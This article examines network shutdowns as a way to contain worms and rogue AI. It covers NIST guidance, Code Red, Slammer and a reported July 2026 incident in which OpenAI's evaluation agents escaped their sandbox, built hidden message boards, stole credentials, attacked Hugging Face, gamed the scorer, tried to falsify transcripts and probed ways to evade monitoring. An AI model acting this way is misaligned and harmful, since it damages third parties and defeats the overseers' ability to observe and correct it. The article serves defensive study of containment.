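# Shutting down networks to contain a rogue AI or self-spreading software

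## What cutting a network does, and what depends on the same connection

A network shutdown deliberately cuts connectivity, on any scale from one computer to a country, to stop a threat from spreading or acting. Organisations have long used shutdowns against human intruders and against worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without a person's help. Shutdowns are now also a proposed response to a rogue AI, an AI system that acts outside the control of its developers and users and in ways they did not intend, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The threat and the defence use the same links. Suppose a worm is moving through a hospital group's network at night. That network also carries the alerts that tell the security team which machines are infected, the patch for the flaw the worm exploits, and the blood results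 and prescriptions that the wards need by morning. Cutting the network would stop the worm from spreading, but it would also block the alerts, the patch and the patient data. If the team leaves the network up, staff can watch the worm and repair machines, but the worm will reach more machines while they work.

Responders distinguish between containment, which stops a threat from spreading or doing further harm; eradication, which removes every working copy; and restoration, which brings systems and services back into use. Cutting a network achieves containment at most. A worm on a disconnected computer is still on the disk and can start spreading again when someone reconnects the computer.

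### From one machine to global routing

The smallest cut takes one machine off the network. A technician unplugs it, or security software blocks its traffic. The machine can then no longer infect others, and a malicious program on it loses its command channel, the connection through which it receives instructions. The machine's users also lose its services, and its logs no longer reach the central store where analysts compare them with logs from elsewhere. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It suggests a milder version, in which security tools automatically move a compromised machine to an isolated network reserved for repairs.

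Even a small cut can remove much of defenders' view of their network if it disconnects a machine they use for monitoring. In December 2020, *Emergency Directive 21-01* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) required federal agencies to immediately disconnect or power down affected versions of SolarWinds Orion, software that organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had hidden malicious code in it. Agencies that complied therefore lost one of their own monitoring tools.

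A larger cut isolates a segment. Segmentation divides a network, usually with firewalls (devices that pass or block traffic according to rules), so that one part can be isolated while the others keep working. Closing the boundary keeps a worm in one segment out of the rest, though the worm goes on copying itself inside. It also cuts off every service that relied on the connection, often more than people expect. In its 2016 guide to recovery, NIST gives the example of an email service that degrades when the directory service it depends on degrades. In industry, the most important boundary runs between office computers and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and substations. Closing it may let a plant keep running while staff remove the worm from the office computers, provided the plant does not need the offices' data to operate.

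An organisation can also disconnect its whole network from the internet at the border. This cuts off outside controllers and stops the theft of data, but movement inside the network continues. Staff lose external email and remote access, customers lose online services, and outside security companies can no longer monitor the network. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) told the worst-affected agencies to plan for 3–5 days in this state, and a companion note for executives, CISA's *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders*, warned of several days offline. Some of an organisation's systems may now be outside the border. CISA listed cutting the link between an organisation's own machines and Microsoft's cloud as a separate step, because the intruders had moved into both.

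Internet service providers can act for many organisations at once by filtering out traffic that matches a description, such as a destination address or a port (the number that marks which service the traffic is for). They can also refuse lookups in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns a name such as example.org into a numerical address. Most customers notice little, but a filter on a port also blocks legitimate services that use it, and blocking a name doesn't stop a program that already has the numerical address. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to consider authorising providers to contain some incidents automatically, such as large floods of junk traffic. A provider may detect an attack sooner than any one customer could, because it can compare events across all its customers.

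A country disconnects itself at its gateways, the cables and operators that carry traffic across the border. Instructions and new copies can then no longer arrive from abroad. Copies already inside can still spread over domestic links, and the country loses foreign cloud services and the software updates and threat reports that its defenders get from abroad.

The last step is global routing, the selection of a path for each packet of data across the separate networks that make up the internet. Networks learn these paths through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), in which each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. When a network withdraws its announcements, the rest of the internet has no path to it, although its cables and computers still work. If networks everywhere did this, the internet would break into isolated parts, and a threat already inside one would remain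 there and could still reach local machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites work by Vermeer at the research organisation RAND that describes a complete global shutdown as particularly difficult, and adds that disruption does not require a complete one.

Gruetzemacher arranges responses to an out-of-control AI system in a similar escalating sequence, from isolating one system, to disrupting networks, to shutting down power, with each step requiring authorisation from a higher level of government. Each step also causes more collateral damage, but does not necessarily bring more benefit. A cut blocks only the traffic that crosses a boundary, and a wider boundary may simply enclose more of the threat and more machines for it to infect.

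### Observation, influence and services

Cutting a network does three kinds of damage. Defenders lose observation because logs, alerts and measurements stop arriving. They also lose influence, the ability to act remotely on the threat or on affected machines by sending a patch, a stop command or a new password. Finally, everyone loses the services that ran over the link.

A disconnected computer may keep writing logs to its own disk, and someone can collect them in person later. But defenders can't recover evidence of behaviour that the cut prevented. A program that would have contacted its controller, revealing the controller's address and its own presence, may now stay inactive. In its recovery guide, NIST warns of a related danger with human intruders. Starting recovery before investigators understand the intrusion may alert the adversary, who then changes tactics, and defenders lose the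 signs that would have led them to other affected machines.

Influence over machines matters most for eradication, because much of the cleaning is also done over the network. In the SolarWinds case, agencies had to reset the master account behind their login tickets twice, and the second reset could begin only after the first had spread through the whole network. CISA therefore asked agencies to keep every machine that needed updating switched on for as long as possible during the eviction. This was feasible because the agencies had cut only their connection to the outside world, so the internal network could still carry the resets and the checks on whether they had worked. If the agencies had also switched off their internal networks, technicians would have had to visit the machines.

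These losses make one another worse. Reconnecting safely requires evidence that systems are clean, so services stay down longer when responders can't observe those systems. Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to check restored systems for signs of compromise, and to fix the root causes, before putting them back into production. NIST's recovery guide also calls for some knowledge of what the adversary wants, and high confidence about how the adversary keeps its access, before recovery starts in earnest. With central logs, analysts can look for such evidence across thousands of machines from one place. Without them, they have to check machine by machine, which delays the return of services. The loss of services also slows responders if they have no email and cannot log in.

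Pressure to reconnect early grows with each day of outage, and early reconnection can waste the whole effort. Gruetzemacher writes that lifting containment in an AI incident before neutralising the threat "essentially resets the clock to the pre-containment conditions." According to CISA, reconnection under the SolarWinds guidance depended on senior leaders' confidence in the work done, and anything new found during the eviction could add tasks. Steve Alder, editor of the trade publication *The HIPAA Journal*, quotes the agency as advising that detection would remain important for hours, days and weeks after reconnection, to verify that the intruders' activity had stopped. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write of AI catastrophes in general that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both control and recovery.

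An out-of-band network eases the problem by providing a separate path for managing equipment when the main network is down. Engineers can use it to read a router's status or change its settings after they have cut everything else. This preserves some observation and influence, but it doesn't help with the hospital's prescriptions. Responders also need a separate way to communicate with each other. CISA and NIST both tell them to keep their discussions off the compromised systems, which NIST says advanced adversaries frequently monitor. An intruder with enough access can read the defenders' plans or alter the logs, so what defenders observe on a live network may be incomplete or false.

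### What an hour of waiting costs

How long defenders can afford to watch depends on how fast the threat grows. While a worm still has plenty of vulnerable machines to infect, its growth is roughly exponential:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

Here N0 is the number of infected machines at the start, t is the time that has passed, and d is the doubling time in the same units. If the worm doubles daily, d is 24 hours, and an hour of watching multiplies the number of infected machines by 2^(1/24), or about 1.03. The threat has grown by about 3 percent. The same hour costs very different amounts at other speeds:

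| Doubling time | 1,000 infected machines after one hour |
|---|---|
| One week | about 1,004 |
| One day | about 1,029 |
| One hour | 2,000 |
| Ten minutes | 64,000 |

The formula fails once the worm begins to run out of machines to infect, because its growth slows and then stops. The formula also measures the number of infected machines rather than the harm done. One server that holds patient records may matter more than a thousand office computers, and doubling time is not a useful measure when an intruder wants to steal a particular file.

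A simple rule, and it is a simplification, sets the growth of the threat against the losses from a cut. Cut when

H > C × T + V

where H is the expected harm that the cut avoids, C is the daily cost of the outage, T is its length in days, and V is the value of the information lost. Take an invented company that loses €2 million for each day offline, expects a three-day outage, and puts the lost information at €1 million. The cut is worthwhile if it averts more than €7 million of harm. Now suppose that the cut also blinds the investigators, so that proving the systems clean takes three more days. The threshold rises to €13 million. V should cover only what the information was worth for other purposes, such as warning other victims, because the extra days already appear in T.

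The rule can also show when a short wait is worthwhile. Suppose the harm is proportional to the number of infected machines and is currently €10 million. If the number doubles daily, waiting another hour adds about €300,000. The wait is worthwhile if the team learns in that hour where to cut and so shortens the outage by a day, which saves €2 million. If the number doubles hourly, the same wait adds €10 million, and almost nothing the team could learn would justify it.

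Nobody knows H or T well when they have to decide. Any estimate of H has to allow for the chance that the alarm is false or that the threat is already on both sides of the boundary, in which case the cut avoids little. The disruption is also rarely the same each day. A hospital may manage on paper for a day and be in serious trouble by the fifth. The rule also treats the choice as yes or no, but defenders can usually compare several cuts and may find that isolating one segment avoids most of the harm with a small part of the disruption.

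### The sequence in NIST's guides

NIST's incident guidance is the usual reference for how these decisions fit together, and Gruetzemacher's plan for AI incidents follows its steps closely. The 2012 version, the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, set out a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, whose lessons inform the next round of preparation. Containment comes early in the third phase because it gives responders time to work out a remedy for the particular incident.

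The April 2025 revision replaced the cycle. Nelson and colleagues explain that when NIST drew up the old model, incidents were relatively rare and organisations usually recovered within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new model uses the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response itself, with containment and eradication both under Respond. Organisations feed lessons back throughout the process. The revision also asks organisations to state in their policies which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. This is easy to neglect, and a team that has to find an executive at three in the morning may delay a shutdown without intending to.

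The 2012 guide gives six criteria for choosing a containment strategy: potential damage to and theft of resources, the need to preserve evidence, service availability, the time and resources needed to carry out the strategy, its effectiveness (partial or full containment), and its duration (an emergency workaround to be removed in four hours, a temporary one to be removed in two weeks, or a permanent solution). The rule above covers all of these except the time and resources needed. Against a fast worm, that criterion may be decisive, because a cut that takes six hours to arrange is of little use when the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes.

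NIST's older guide lets staff study an attacker by redirecting them into a sandbox, an isolated environment, if the legal department agrees. It rejects other ways of letting a known compromise continue, because the attacker could gain more access or reach other systems, and the organisation may be liable if the attacker uses its machines against someone else. The 2025 revision repeats that deliberate delay can be dangerous, but it treats observation as a legitimate aim that organisations have to balance against quick recovery.

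The 2012 NIST guide also warns that some attacks do more damage when defenders contain them. In its example, a malicious process regularly sends a short test message, called a ping, to another machine. When a handler disconnects the infected computer, the pings fail, and the process may respond by overwriting or encrypting everything on the hard drive. The guide therefore advises handlers not to assume that a disconnected machine is safe from further damage.

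The containment section of the 2025 revision does not repeat this warning. The omission is weak evidence that the danger has passed, because Nelson and colleagues left out most operational detail, reasoning that it changes too often for a fixed document. To preserve evidence, the older guide advises taking a snapshot of a system as soon as anyone suspects an incident. This is also a partial precaution against data loss. A full copy of the disk would save the data, but the malicious program keeps its connection while the copy runs.

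## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a language model that runs commands on a computer to complete a task. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

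OpenAI and Hugging Face both had to contain the agents, but neither knew until 20 July that they were dealing with the same ones. Hugging Face could only defend its own machines. OpenAI ran the computers on which the agents worked, so it could stop them there.

### A repair that held for two days

OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents two weeks before the attack. The agents could fetch software packages through a shared internal store, Artifactory. Since May, some had also used it to leave notes for one another, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

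Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the store and it failed. While restoring it the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt store online early on 6 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI had believed the problem fixed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), but the agents rebuilt the board through a completely different mechanism.

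The repair had closed the routes responders knew about, but the agents that built the second board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the internet access were available. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp the significance of the communication between agents, so they restored the service without the understanding that NIST's recovery guide recommends. A longer closure would probably have done little harm, since the store served research and the main effect would have been delayed tests.

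### Hugging Face's response

The attack on Hugging Face's production systems lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker process to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They ran code on 41 of the company's dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

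Cutting the agents' command channel would have been difficult. For part of the attack, they left instructions in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, and a program on the compromised machines checked it every five seconds. Other traffic passed through ordinary public web services. Blocking one suspicious outside address would have missed much of this traffic, and a wider block would have affected legitimate users.

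Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes targeted repairs rather than a general disconnection. The company closed the flaws the agents had used to enter, removed their foothold, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal would page someone within minutes on any day of the week. The company apologised for "any disruption" but reported no outage.

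Hugging Face rebuilt far more machines than investigators could prove were compromised. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), reports that the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The agents had scattered code from their test exercises across the systems, and staff struggled to tell it from rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence, so they rebuilt any system they were unsure about.

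Hugging Face's investigators wanted to use AI models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events, but safety filters on the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack code from an attacker. The team instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers and did in hours what the team says would usually take days. A local model also keeps working when an organisation has cut its internet connection.

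It is unclear how much Hugging Face contributed to ending the attack. The last agent action it recovered dates from the afternoon of 13 July, but many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could not find out why, as they report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

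### Five and a half hours on 19 July

After reading Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not detect the problem itself until 19 July at 12:03 UTC, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the package store. This was nearly eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access. OpenAI's timeline shows what the agents did between the alert and the first attempt to stop them.

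| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens and read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents complete an assigned ExploitGym challenge |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

Some of these agents ran on a different model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. They regained administrator access with key material and code that earlier agents had left in the store's readable cache. Ending the earlier runs had not removed the threat, because a new agent could pick up the tools and carry on. Removing a threat like this requires cleaning shared storage as well as stopping running programs.

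The connection with Hugging Face emerged on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points to this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

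By then OpenAI had cut off much of the network access within its research environment. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Later that day OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere, cut all outbound network access from the containers where research agents worked, and blocked their access to the package store. It also rebuilt the compromised cluster, including its database and storage. OpenAI reports no effect on its products' functions or availability. The research environment was separate enough from the products that OpenAI could isolate it while keeping them running.

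Finding every running copy of the responsible model took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving that family of models was shut down, and they had locked the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. Four days later it found and shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic. OpenAI needed ten days to find every copy on its own computers, so a developer's preparations for an emergency stop should include a list of its models and where they run.

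### Why the records survived

OpenAI could cut the agents' connections without losing the evidence of what they had done, because the agents' commands, messages and written reasoning were on OpenAI's own systems. Investigators read them afterwards. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, working with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs.

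They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Over 50 agents had joined within hours of the first message, and more arrived as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI's own test runs supplied the new participants, although the growth looks a little like a worm's. OpenAI could have cut off that supply by halting the launches, without changing the network.

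Hugging Face, working from the agents' actions, believed that the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, drawing on the agents' written reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score.

These records have weaknesses. The agents researched ways to alter or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. Wijk and colleagues found successful, small-scale falsification in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, where an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile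 unless they refer to different records.

Wijk and colleagues also missed a small part of the agents' activity, used AI agents that were often unreliable to read most of the material, and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information. They did not check OpenAI's report. Even so, their evidence is far better than what investigators usually have about an intruder's intentions.

The 956 secrets the agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, although OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials. On 22 October, METR and Redwood disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The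 Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### An agent on unidentified hardware

Until 20 July, Hugging Face did not know what hardware the agents were running on or which model they used. It could close flaws, replace credentials and rebuild machines, but it could not stop the agents or prevent them from attacking someone else. Cutting its entire connection to the internet would have ended the agents' access to Hugging Face, but they would have kept everything they had already copied.

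While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' records from an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary of its later investigation, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Investigators learned in detail what the agents had done, but the count of 700 participants and the reasoning behind the attack came from OpenAI's records. If the agents had been running on a criminal group's servers, or on computers rented under a false name, investigators could not have obtained that second set of records.

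An AI system could create this situation by itself by copying its own model to an outside computer and running it there. OpenAI's account describes agents copying credentials, private code and data, but no agent copying its own weights. Some of what they did would be useful for self-replication. They took full control of a customer's machine at a cloud provider, kept a working connection to it and enrolled it in Hugging Face's private network. To run independently, they would also have had to obtain the weights, move very large files out of OpenAI and find hardware powerful enough to run the model. OpenAI reports no attempt at this, so the incident is poor evidence about whether the agents could have done it. The copies that OpenAI tracked down in July were on its own infrastructure, where it could shut them down.

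### Stop rules and pauses

Since the incident, OpenAI has been extending automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Under a new rule, the paged teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 27 June, the run had continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. If the new rule had applied to the 19 July alert, the pause would have come at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

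OpenAI is also working on a system that would terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page within a short period. Another tool in development would let responders halt all work across the company that involves a given agent, task or type of workload. The value of both depends on detection. OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but Wijk and colleagues found agents trying to falsify the records that such monitoring relies on.

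The company also paused much of its research. OpenAI wrote in August that immediately after the incident it had stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on work that could execute code, and that this had caused great cost and delays. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, were still on hold then, while smaller runs continued.

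OpenAI paused a second time in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause covered training, evaluation and other use of OpenAI's most capable models wherever they could use tools. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, with internet access barred.

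This restoration was more careful than the one in early July because OpenAI tested its repairs against the kind of agent they had to contain. The testers found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, but this does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit. By late October, OpenAI's wider review had led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times.

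### The dispute over "rogue"

Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* used the word "rogue", which is central to much of the later argument. People close to the incident have described it more mildly. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

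There is a good case for blaming OpenAI's security and test design. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's own figures also point to the test's design. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI restored the instructions and software that its customers use. Schneier also holds the company responsible. He asks why it does not face charges under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and compares the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped.

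But weak security explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. Wijk and colleagues describe agents joining the attack after recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned, and it found that probing of off-limits infrastructure had increased during one of the training runs used to produce the main model. The agents were rogue in the sense that they acted outside OpenAI's control and against its intentions, however lax the security was. The evidence does not support calling them rogue in the sense of being malicious or wanting to escape for its own sake.

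The agents' persistence matters more for containment than the label does. A program with a fixed method stays locked out until someone changes it, but these agents lost their message board and internet access on 5 July and found new ways to reach both within three days.

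## Code Red and Slammer, and how fast a cut has to come

Unlike OpenAI's agents, the worms Code Red (2001) and Slammer (2003) could not change their methods, but they spread so fast that most defenders acted after the damage was done. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and partner institutions could measure both worms because each sent packets to addresses it picked at random. Some of those packets went to large blocks of addresses that no computer used, and by recording that traffic the researchers could estimate how far the worm had spread.

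### Code Red

Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June 2001, and the worm's first version appeared on 12 July. That version spread slowly because every copy worked through the same list of addresses, so new copies kept trying machines that earlier copies had already reached. In a variant that began to spread on 19 July, each copy generated its own list and tried about 11 addresses a second. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours, with a peak of over 2,000 new infections a minute. The worm then stopped spreading at midnight UTC because its author had programmed it to switch to attacking the White House website at that time.

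Patching was far too slow to help that day. Among infected machines researchers later sampled, the patched share rose by about 1.5 percent a day in late July and jumped from 32 to 64 percent only after the worm started spreading again on 1 August.

Some internet providers temporarily blocked port 80 in both directions. Port 80 carries ordinary web traffic, so the block cut off legitimate websites along with the worm. Other networks had routers that could look inside a connection for the worm's text and let other web traffic through. These measures protected parts of the internet but did not halt the worm.

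One filter, installed to relieve congestion, also cut off the researchers' best data on the worm. At 16:30 UTC on 19 July, near the peak, a campus router began blocking outside traffic to the network where they were recording the worm's packets. The researchers fell back on sampled traffic records from the router, which had a half-hour gap, and never learned how long the peak lasted. A security team whose sensors sit behind its own filter would lose live data in the same way, but sensors on the outer side would keep recording.

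### Slammer

Slammer began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. The whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address before sending its attack, but Slammer sent itself without waiting, so the main limit on its speed was the infected machine's internet connection. Early on, an average copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second.

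Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, give or take a second. By the growth formula given earlier, one minute's delay therefore multiplied the number by

2^(60/8.5) ≈ 133

Early on, Slammer multiplied by a factor of between about 80 and 256 each minute, allowing for the margin of error. Code Red, which doubled about every 37 minutes, grew by only 2 percent in a minute. Slammer slowed after about three minutes because its copies were competing for bandwidth, but within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines. It infected at least 75,000 machines in total.

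Within an hour, many networks were dropping all packets addressed to UDP port 1434. (UDP is a method of sending packets without first setting up a connection.) *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes this as the ideal case for a filter, because the worm was easy to recognise and used one port, which existing routers could block and which little essential traffic needed. The port's legitimate user was SQL Server's Resolution Service, which helps programs find the right database on a server (Bassill, *SQL Slammer*). Some remote database connections may therefore have failed, but almost everything the filters blocked was the worm. Moore and colleagues think that if Slammer had attacked through port 80 or port 53 (which carries DNS lookups), a filter could have done more harm than the worm did.

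Even the earliest filters came long after Slammer had reached nearly every machine it could infect, so they did not contain its spread. They did limit the damage and restore services by stopping the flood of packets, which had saturated many organisations' connections, crashed routers and knocked out some of Bank of America's cash machines.

A quieter worm would have been harder to deal with. The researchers estimate that if Slammer had stopped sending after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

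### Davis-Besse

Slammer knocked out two monitoring systems at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, although nobody had cut a connection. The owner's firewall blocked port 1434, but the worm came in through a consultant's line that entered the corporate network behind the firewall, and it spread from there to the plant's own network. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in an August 2003 notice, reported that computers there slowed during the morning as the traffic built up. At 4:50 p.m. the plant lost its safety parameter display, which summarises critical readings, for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant process computer failed 23 minutes after the display and was unavailable for 6 hours and 9 minutes. If those times are local, the display failed more than 16 hours after the worm's release, when networks elsewhere had been filtering it since the early morning.

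The consequences were small. The worm did not affect the plant's control and protection functions, and an analogue backup to the display kept working, according to a press report reprinted by Information Security News. The reactor had been out of service since February 2002 and held no fuel. But operators regularly use both lost systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, an NRC spokesman told CBS News. Markey (2003), a member of Congress, asked the commission in a letter what the loss would have meant if the reactor had been running, and whether staff could then have safely shut down the infected server.

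Staff ended the infection by isolating that server, patching it and reconnecting it. Slammer existed only in memory, so switching the machine off removed it. Keeping a network up to watch a threat works only while the threat leaves enough capacity for the monitoring traffic. Slammer didn't leave enough at Davis-Besse, and disconnecting one machine helped restore monitoring.

### The quarantine simulation

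How quickly would defenders have to act to stop such a worm from spreading? Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a 2003 study, simulated the answer. They used a standard epidemic model in which every machine is either susceptible or infected:

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

Here i is the infected fraction of the vulnerable machines and β is the rate at which one infected machine reaches vulnerable ones. While i is small, this gives the exponential growth of the earlier formula, and the factor 1 − i then slows it. For a worm that picks addresses at random,

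β = r × N / 2^32

where r is the number of addresses each copy tries per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines and 2^32, about 4.3 billion, is the number of possible addresses.

The simulated worm resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 tries a second. The researchers compared two methods. Address blocking drops all traffic from a list of machines identified as infected, and defenders must constantly update the list. Content filtering drops any packet that contains the worm's signature, a recognisable piece of its code, so one update works against every copy. A method succeeded if it kept infections to 1 percent of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours. Because luck in the first few hits strongly affects the spread, the researchers judged each method by the 95th percentile of at least 100 runs. With no containment, the worm infected 55 percent of the machines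 in four hours on average, and 80 percent at the 95th percentile.

Address blocking contained the simulated worm if every machine on the internet took part and defenders reacted within 20 minutes. By the formula, a copy making 10 tries a second needs 2^32 / (10 × 360,000) seconds, or about 20 minutes, to hit a vulnerable machine. If defenders block each copy sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, and the outbreak dies out. Content filtering could wait two hours, because the worm spread freely until the signature went out but then stopped everywhere at once. These limits may be stricter than the real Code Red required, because the simulated worm at first doubled about every 14 minutes by the formula, compared with the 37 minutes measured in 2001.

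Faster worms leave much less time. At 100 tries a second, keeping infections to 10 percent required a reaction within 3 minutes for address blocking and 18 minutes for content filtering. At 1,000 tries a second, content filtering had to start within 2 minutes. Slammer tried more addresses but had fewer vulnerable machines to find, and in the model it is equivalent to about 830 tries a second in the Code Red population. The limit for Slammer is therefore roughly 2 minutes for content filtering and about 14 seconds for address blocking. No team can react within 14 seconds by hand, and an automatic system would also need to be accurate, since a false alarm would cut off a healthy machine.

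The simulation also tested what happens when only some networks take part, using a map of 11,582 networks and a two-hour reaction time against the Code Red-like worm.

| Who filters by content | Result after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Customer networks in 75 percent of all networks | More than 25 percent infected |
| The 20 best-connected providers | A minority infected |
| The 40 best-connected providers | Less than 5 percent infected |

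Forty providers made up about a third of one percent of the networks on the map, but most traffic between other networks passed through them, so a coordinated filter looks feasible, at least against a worm as slow as Code Red. Against a worm making 100 tries a second, even the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18 percent, however quickly they reacted. About 0.3 percent of the paths between networks avoided all of those providers, and a fast worm could infect enough machines to spread along those paths.

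Slowing a worm down is less disruptive than blocking it. Moore and colleagues discuss a proposal to limit how often each computer may contact new addresses, which could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten without much effect on ordinary use. With the full tenfold slowdown, the number of computers infected by Slammer would have doubled about every 85 seconds. That is still too fast for people to respond, but it would give an automatic filter several more minutes to act.

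### Worms without a fixed signature

Content filtering did better in the simulation because every copy of the worm contained the same code. According to a footnote in the study, if a worm kept changing its code, filters would in the extreme case need a separate signature for each infected machine, and would work no better than blocking addresses. The time available to respond to the simulated Code Red would then fall from two hours to 20 minutes.

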